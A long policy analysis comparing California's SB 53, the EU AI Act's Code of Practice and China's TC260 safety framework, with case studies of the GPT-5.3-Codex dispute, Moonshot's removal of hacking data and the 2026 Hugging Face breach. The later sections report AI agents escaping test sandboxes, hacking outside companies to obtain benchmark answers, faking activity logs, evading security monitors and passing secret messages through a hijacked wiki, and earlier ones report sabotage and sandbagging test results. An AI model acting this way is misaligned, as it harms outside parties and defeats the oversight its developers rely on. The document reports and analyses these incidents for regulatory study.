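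By making developers' published commitments enforceable, SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer is considering a commitment to hold back any model whose biology filters fail an outside test. It expects one model in ten to fail and each delay to cost $50 million. Before SB 53, it could publish the commitment and drop it if a delay proved too expensive. Under SB 53, if it always obeys the law, the commitment will cost it an average of $5 million per model. If it is willing to break the commitment and pay the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, the average falls to $100,000, before legal fees and bad publicity. Promising only "suitable" filters would avoid nearly all of these costs, so the financial reason to write a weak framework is strongest for the developers most committed to obeying the law.

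A developer can weaken its framework by raising the threshold at which safeguards become necessary, replacing a number with a word such as "adequate", or leaving the decision to an internal committee. It can also keep demanding wording until a model is about to fall short, then amend it, as long as it publishes a justification.

The usual reply to concerns about weak frameworks is that everyone can see them. The California Legislature expected transparency to advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", and wrote that ample evidence would help policymakers recognise leading safety practices. A researcher can compare two companies' frameworks and point out that only one contains a number, and a business customer can ask why. A developer that deletes a commitment has to explain the change in public, and its employees will read the explanation.

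Publishing a safety framework probably does more to discourage a developer from suddenly weakening it than to improve one that was vague from the start. Journalists can easily report that a sentence was deleted, but it takes an expert to notice that a threshold is too high. Customers may not care much about the framework, because a firm that buys a coding assistant gets all the benefit of a more capable model and bears only a tiny share of the risk that someone uses it to start an epidemic. Publication works best if there are outsiders who have the time and skill to read frameworks closely and no product of their own to sell.

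### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made the first public accusation under the clause five weeks after the law took effect. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning it might help people automate serious attacks on computer systems.

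OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. This wording gives OpenAI broad discretion, and an internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards are enough. The framework also links High cyber capability to more specific safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

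OpenAI replied that its framework did not require the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, because they are needed only where High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that it had clarified the meaning in the system card released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in the model. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability, so it had relied on tests that it considered reasonable proxies.

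Critics disputed both parts of OpenAI's answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored the bill, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. He accused OpenAI of claiming ambiguity when it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked the relevant autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led international benchmarks for completing tasks on its own.

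An outside reading from before the dispute supports the Midas Project's interpretation of the wording, though not completely. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from April 2025, summarised the rule as saying that High cyber capability triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. It did not mention autonomy as a further condition, but its author qualified the summary with "probably".

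The evidence on autonomy is also mixed. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes 15 simulated cyberattacks that each required a model to plan and carry out a long chain of steps. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 12 of them, or 80 percent, while three earlier OpenAI models had managed between 47 and 60 percent. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But Irregular, a security company that tested the model independently, found that it could not solve any challenge in another set designed to test the planning of multi-stage attacks. A model can improve a great deal and still fall short of a threshold, and without a reliable test, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-5.3-Codex had fallen short.

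The results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, were more awkward for OpenAI. In sabotage tests, where Apollo told the model to undermine another model's training, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.88 out of 1, against 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo seldom saw it deceive covertly, although it sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its abilities. Apollo cautioned that gains of this size may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI's case for not needing the misalignment safeguards was largely such an argument.

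If the dispute reached a court, the judge would first have to decide how to read an ambiguous framework. SB 53 contains no rule on this beyond the general instruction to interpret the act liberally. Deferring to the developer on ambiguous wording would reward vague drafting. Reading ambiguities against the developer would encourage clearer language, but it might also lead companies to cut commitments that an outsider could misread. The judge might also ask whether OpenAI's explanation in the system card amounted to a change in the framework, in which case the company owed the public a modified framework with a justification.

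Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The dispute shows how the incentive to write vaguely could work in practice. The accusation concerned one of the few parts of OpenAI's framework that seemed to name a trigger and a response. Nobody accused OpenAI of failing to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, a phrase that would be very hard to enforce.

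### What the Attorney General has done since

In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including its AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has not publicly sought a penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex since then.

*GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the system card for a model OpenAI released in March, includes a section on misalignment risks and internal deployment. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, some experts again doubted that the company had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*,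 2026).

The Midas Project's second accusation, made in September, depends less on interpretation. In May, OpenAI had published a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal duties. The company said it would assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, it would place the model in one of three risk tiers, each with different safeguards. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

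OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as explaining how its practices fit specific regulations. The system cards contain assessments under the older framework, but according to the Midas Project, that framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. If so, it would still have to explain why its transparency reports contain no summary of assessments it carried out under its legal framework.

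This episode complicates the prediction that developers will write weaker promises. Four months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI committed to more specific steps than the law requires. European law may be the reason. Every signatory of the EU Code must assess the same four dangers, and the Code also requires risk tiers. A company that writes one document for both markets can make a European commitment enforceable by California's Attorney General. The episode also suggests that more precise commitments do not by themselves produce compliance.

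California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, two months after his office said it was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reported that the state wants money and a court order to stop the company's dangerous testing. OpenAI responded that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

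The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. One allegation still resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public of careful monitoring and secure test environments while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as misleading ones, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. For now, the state's biggest case about broken safety promises relies on statutes much older than SB 53, which was written for the purpose, and no court has yet ruled on what it means to comply with a framework.

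### Public documents and confidential ones

The Midas Project could make its February accusation because OpenAI's framework and system card were both public. It compared them and objected within about a week of the release. Under the EU Code, the full framework and model report go only to the AI Office, so a watchdog group might have had nothing precise enough to compare. The public in California may even read a developer's risk summaries before the AI Office receives the full model report, which can arrive after release.

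But the Midas Project could not settle the dispute it started, because the system card contains only a public summary of OpenAI's internal report on its cyber safeguards. OpenAI withheld details that might help attackers. Outsiders also had to take the company's word for what its experts had concluded about the model's autonomy. In Europe, the AI Office could check such claims against the model report and ask for more information. California's officials start with roughly the same information as the public, plus incident reports and the summaries on internal use. They can issue subpoenas, but in the Hugging Face case the Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered them with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

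*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Lawmakers had removed the main remedy for this, a requirement for independent audits from 2030, while the bill was in the Assembly.

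Publication helps people notice when a developer's reports contradict its promises. It is much less useful for checking whether those reports are true or whether the safeguards they describe work. Confidential reporting is worse for exposing contradictions but better for checking these claims, provided that the regulator has enough experts to study what it receives and is willing to act on it. The largest developers must now both publish and report confidentially, so a contradiction that someone notices in a Californian document could prompt the AI Office to ask for the evidence behind it.

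### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank AEI, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, adds an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California generally allows 15 days. A dedicated office could develop the expertise to question a framework before a watchdog or an accident draws attention to it.

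A CSIS comparison of state and international rules helps explain why the three laws are similar. It found that the more demanding state bills had failed, while the modest ones that became law mirrored what the industry was already doing. Developers can probably satisfy much of the three laws with one framework, which keeps their costs down, but a weak commitment in that framework would be weak in all three states.

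## China's advisory safety framework

SB 53 lets a developer choose its own promises but requires it to keep them. In China, by contrast, a government-backed committee recommends specific safeguards against catastrophic risk, such as keeping weapons knowledge out of a model's training data, and developers are free to ignore them. How Chinese developers handle these risks is therefore some evidence of how far companies go without a legal duty.

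### Who wrote the framework and for whom

TC260, the standards committee that publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the committee drew on research laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, for version 2.0. Some of the developers the framework advises therefore helped to write it.

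The introduction to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists a broad audience, from governments and international organisations to companies and individuals. Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly for Chinese developers, ministries and standards bodies. TC260 released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event, even though the UN General Assembly met the following week. The first version had already led to Chinese technical standards.

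The framework carries no penalty of its own. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, described version 3.0 as guidance rather than mandatory law in a broadcast interview included in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He added that regulators can still use it as a standard when supervising companies, and that customers may trust a company more if it follows the advice. If he is right, a company that ignored the framework could find it harder to defend its conduct in an investigation under another law.

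Parts of the advice may also become binding. TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards four months after version 1.0, and China's standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading AI risk. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

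China's new rules have so far barely addressed catastrophic risks. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that official guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly, and that a new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law added no legal requirements.

### Advice on weapons and loss of control

In version 2.0, TC260 recommended that developers exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. It also warned that terrorists might obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers a question. Filtering the training data does not prevent this, because a model that was not trained on any paper about virus design may still be able to find one online and explain it. The developer would also need to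 control what the model can look up.

On loss of control, TC260 advised developers to let humans make the final decision at critical stages of an AI system's operation. For "extreme situations", it suggested circuit breakers and one-click controls that would stop the system. These mechanisms work only on computers run by the developer or a cooperative customer. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and nobody can switch off every downloaded copy.

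TC260 recognised part of this problem, warning that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. But its main technical answer was to strengthen assessments of how flaws spread from one model to others built on it. Sheehan and Singer found this unsatisfying. A developer might learn from an assessment that criminals could retrain its model, but the assessment would not stop them.

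Version 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on how capable the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. This method suits a hospital's diagnostic tool better than a general-purpose model with thousands of uses, and the grading standard that TC260 proposed was for AI applications. A frontier developer would still have to decide which of its model's possible uses should determine the grade.

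The recommended measures cover a system's life from research to everyday use. Geopolitechs counted more than 30 in version 2.0. During research and development, the developer should be able to return to an earlier version of a model if a new one goes wrong. Before deployment, it should check third-party tools for security flaws. While the system is running, the operator should keep logs and watermark the system's output. Users should get advice about sensitive data and overreliance. TC260 added organisational measures such as ethical reviews, shared databases of risks and a national system for assessing AI safety.

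TC260 kept this structure in version 3.0, released in September 2026, and added an appendix on managing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It still called innovation the first priority and risk prevention the starting point and goal of governance.

In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report on version 3.0 of the framework, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a centre under the internet regulator, said in the same report that China still lacked routine professional testing for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Without such tests, regulators can use a spot check to confirm that a company has a safeguard, but not that it works.

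It is hard to know how much weight Beijing gives to catastrophic risk, because version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, many of them about information and social stability. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* described a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Official concern has probably grown since. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks.

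### Three measures in three jurisdictions

A developer that ignored the Chinese advice might still breach European or Californian law if those laws covered its model. The table shows what the developer would face in each place for ignoring three of TC260's measures.

| Measure in China's framework | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude weapons data from training | No penalty under the framework | No penalty if other safeguards reduce the risk enough. Otherwise the Commission can require mitigation and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No penalty unless a large developer's own framework promises the exclusion. Breaking that promise can cost up to $1 million per violation |
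| Install circuit breakers or one-click controls | No penalty under the framework | The same powers apply if the developer fails to mitigate the risk of losing control. It may choose a different safeguard | A large developer must publish how it manages the risk that a model used in-house evades oversight. It can be penalised for omitting this or for breaking a promise to install a shutdown control |
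| Grade risks and match safeguards to the grade | No penalty under the framework | A Code signatory without risk tiers for the four compulsory risks breaks its commitment and may have trouble showing that it complies with Article 55. Other developers need an adequate alternative | A large developer can be penalised if its framework does not explain how it sets and applies thresholds. It may set them where it likes |

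TC260's framework advises developers to filter their training data and install a shutdown control. This is more concrete than EU or California law, neither of which specifically requires these measures. But TC260's framework is advisory, so it doesn't require a developer that skips them to do anything else instead. In the EU, such a developer must reduce the risk in some other way, and in California, a large developer must still keep the commitments in its own framework.

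The choice of safeguard matters most for models with public weights, because users can remove a model's filters more easily than they can add knowledge that was left out of its training. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so excluding dangerous training data may be the most useful safeguard on TC260's list for them.

### What Chinese developers do voluntarily

China has binding rules on AI-generated content and on registering public AI services, but their main purpose is to control politically sensitive information. Companies have mostly addressed catastrophic risk through voluntary commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by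 attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety work.

The commitments contain no thresholds for dangerous capabilities and no penalties. They also do not seem to have led the main signatories to publish detailed safety frameworks. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) assessed eight leading developers almost a year later, it found no public safety framework for three of them: Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. A company may have unpublished internal rules, but outsiders cannot check its conduct against them in the way the Midas Project checked OpenAI's conduct against its published rules.

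CAICT is a state research institute closely involved in the alliance. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) similarly describes companies' defences across the industry as still exploratory and states that the industry urgently needs a comprehensive framework for action.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published the detailed Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It covers risk identification, thresholds, analysis, mitigation and governance. For each danger, it uses a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" to mark unacceptable risk. Under the framework, a developer whose model crosses a yellow line should strengthen its safeguards and limit deployment. If the model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

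The laboratory's framework is much closer to the EU Code than to TC260's five grades because it connects a test result to a decision to stop. When the laboratory applied the framework to a group of recent Chinese and foreign models, none crossed a red line, but for most of them it could not rule out that they had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Like other voluntary rules, the framework constrains only the companies that adopt it.

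Chinese companies publish some safety tests. DeepSeek included an evaluation of its R1 model in a 2025 *Nature* article, but it dealt mainly with harmful content and ways around the model's safeguards, and much less with catastrophic risk. Independent testing has filled part of this gap. Concordia AI, which runs a platform that monitors frontier models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Companies have also begun to change how they work. A newsletter reported in autumn 2026 that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that ByteDance had created a safety department.

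### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack data

The clearest case of a Chinese developer giving up some capability for safety came in October 2026. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, found that its models were getting better at breaking into software with further training, although it had not set out to teach them hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at practice tasks. Moonshot removed both from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

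Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the filtering. In each task, the model received the source code and compiled version of a widely used program, such as the Linux kernel, and a short hint. It had three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw and run code of its choice. The unfiltered version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 percent.

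The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model still succeeded at 81 percent of the attacks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that its predecessor, Kimi K3, had succeeded at only 33.3 percent. Removing the data therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement that further training would otherwise have brought. When Moonshot announced the model, it planned to publish the weights by 4 November, which would let anyone download it.

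AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quoted Moonshot as not wanting open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a more modest aim than making K3.1 Pro harmless. Moonshot argued that the model met this aim because it was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that dangerous capabilities should spread gradually and that open models help defenders, for instance by letting organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review.

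The scores fit the stated aim fairly well. In Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 percent of the tasks. K3.1 Pro scored lower than V4.1-Flash, but would have scored higher without the filtering.

Moonshot may have had other reasons too. Constantin noted that Kimi K3 had drawn scrutiny in August after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers, and that the White House had accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips. About a week before the announcement, Beijing also proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. The proposal probably came too late to explain the decision, since Moonshot had to remove the data before it finished training, but the company may have anticipated it. Neither AsiaOne nor Maier reported that Moonshot cited the AI Safety Governance Framework.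 In version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 had advised developers to exclude training data on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, but not data on hacking.

Moonshot's decision shows that a developer can reduce a dangerous capability, measure the result and publish it without a law requiring any of this. But the level of hacking ability that Moonshot considers acceptable for open weights depends on its competitors. If closed models become better at hacking every few months, that level rises after a short delay. A signatory of the EU Code would have to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable, and would find it hard to do so only by pointing to a more dangerous model. Moonshot can also drop the principle for its next release, whereas a large developer in California that had written it into its safety framework would have to follow it or publicly justify a change.

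## Incident reporting and the Hugging Face breach

Moonshot chose what to tell the public about its model's hacking ability, but developers under EU or Californian law must report certain incidents to the authorities. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during internal testing. This was the most serious incident of its kind so far, but it is doubtful that either law required OpenAI to report it.

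### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES. The act recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
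- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three kinds of reportable incident all require actual harm. Stealing the weights of the world's most capable model would not be a reportable incident until somebody was injured.

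A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Even a dangerous event is subject to the 24-hour limit only if it fits one of the four definitions.

The report can be brief. Under the code's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the form has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or describe its response. If it learns more later, it may file an amended report.

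Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES, so a company attacked by an AI model could file its own report. The agency must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. California's public records law does not apply to developers' reports. From 2027, Cal OES will send the legislature and the governor an annual anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

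### The EU's definition and the Code's deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*) but sets no fixed deadline. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

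Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool, and it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents expressly excludes the Article 55 duty. The law firm Latham & Watkins listed the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code of Practice leaves unanswered. Developers do have a template for their reports. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates it to 4 November 2025 and notes that its fields follow the Code.

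The Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed limits for the first report. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces them.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
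| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Signatories have less time to report a cyberattack than a death, probably because an attack can spread while they are still writing the report. The deadline is counted from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion about the cause is enough, so the signatory can't wait until it is certain.

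The second row of the table matters because the Code clearly covers serious cyberattacks, while the Act's own definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Under the Act, the theft of a company's private code may count as serious harm to property, and a leak of customers' data might count as a breach of their fundamental rights, but a lawyer could dispute either point.

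A first report under the Code covers the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the developer's response and any actions the developer recommends to the authorities. The developer must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report includes an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. It gives officials much more information than California's four items do.

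### How the breach came to light

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own models were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and meant to confine the models to an isolated test environment. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the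 intrusion to its own testing.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. According to The Next Web's summary, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the models had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. The report also showed that OpenAI had known of a problem for weeks. In late May, one of its teams noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised another alert, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several warnings.

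Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had done the same to three more, and Meta has reported that its AI gained unauthorised access to outside systems. OpenAI also confirmed on 5 September that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another.

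### Whether California required a report

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, checked the Hugging Face breach against SB 53's categories of reportable incidents. They easily ruled out the three categories based on harm. Nobody was killed or hurt, which excludes the categories for tampering with weights and for loss of control. The financial damage was far below $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk had materialised. OpenAI may well have lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 does not require it to report a loss of control that injures no one.

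The fourth category, whose first element is deception of the developer, is harder to rule out. Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers. The models might equally have been using every available means to solve the task, and the public accounts in July did not show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

Later evidence supports the view that the agents had used deception to subvert monitoring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, also found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, though they made less effort to avoid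 humans. Developers rely on activity logs to monitor their models, so faking them looks very much like this kind of deception. OpenAI could still argue that deception requires an intention to mislead, which is hard to prove of a model.

Second, the behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED read this as excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exemption more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking ability on set tasks in a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, since the act exempts an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which means the deception rather than any misconduct. On the broader reading, a developer could exclude most pre-release incidents from the law, since it is nearly always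 testing a new model for something.

The third element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the main obstacle. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that almost every improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential for harm to some degree. A breach that injured nobody and cost little is also far less severe than an event that kills more than 50 people.

There is a reasonable case on the other side, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control, and the Hugging Face breach involved both. But the definition also requires harm on a very large scale, and it is hard to say how much the breach should raise estimates of that risk. If an expert raised her estimate of such a disaster from one in 10,000 a year to one in 5,000, the estimated risk would double but still be tiny. The act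 doesn't say whether that counts as a material increase.

Cal OES decided that OpenAI did not have to report the breach. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its homeland security division, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the act was not meant to require a report each time an AI company was involved in a security breach. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so the evidence about faked logs was not yet public. That evidence strengthens the case on deception, but the agency could still reach the same decision because of the third element.

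Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the one on the German website either. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the act. The New York and Illinois laws will not cover much more, because they define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter, but it makes no difference for incidents outside that definition.

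### Who told the European Commission

The Hugging Face breach fits the Code's category of a serious cyberattack, so a signatory would have five days to report it. Accounts differ on how EU officials found out. On 28 July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) quoted Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, as complaining that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Three days later, a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents privately before these became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters).

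The official is a more reliable source than Benifei on what the Commission knew, because the companies had briefed the Commission and not the Parliament. Both statements can be true if Benifei meant himself and his fellow lawmakers. Most likely, OpenAI told the Commission about its role shortly before 21 July, and the Parliament and everyone else learned of it from the company's announcement.

This doesn't establish that OpenAI complied with the Code. The official gave no date for the briefing, so it is unclear whether it came within five days of OpenAI learning that its models were involved. A private conversation may also have left out much of what a first report must contain, and the official said that the companies were still sending information.

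OpenAI's record on other incidents is worse. In May, its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission later acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted a report the AI Act required.

OpenAI filed an EU incident report on the German wiki, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when it arrived. Outside researchers discovered the wiki, where the agents had produced roughly 18,000 posts over two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that nothing was stolen and nobody had demonstrated measurable harm, so it is hard to tell which of the Code's deadlines applied. It also cited an earlier Reuters finding that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly.

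### Whether the AI Act reaches unreleased models

OpenAI arguably also had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach to the Commission. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on AI models before a company places them on the market. OpenAI says that an internal research model it never released mainly drove the intrusion. For this reason, Küsters concluded in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

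The structure of the Act supports that conclusion. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described it to Soares as "product legislation", built around the moment when a company puts something on the market or into service. Such a law normally doesn't cover work in a manufacturer's laboratory and applies only when the product goes on sale. If the Commission could apply the Act to a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use, the research exemption would lose much of its meaning.

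The Commission and others have answered this in several ways, and some of the answers are better than others.

One argument for applying the EU AI Act is that the exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. On this view, models that attack a real company's servers are in the real world, whatever their developer intended. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. However, real-world testing usually means a trial that a company has chosen to run in real-world conditions, and OpenAI had chosen to test its models in a controlled environment.

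The Commission has suggested that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Recital 97 of the Act gives this some support, because it excludes a company's own model used for purely internal processes only if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A test that ends inside another company's servers is arguably no longer a purely internal process. The Commission told MLex that it would assess incidents case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

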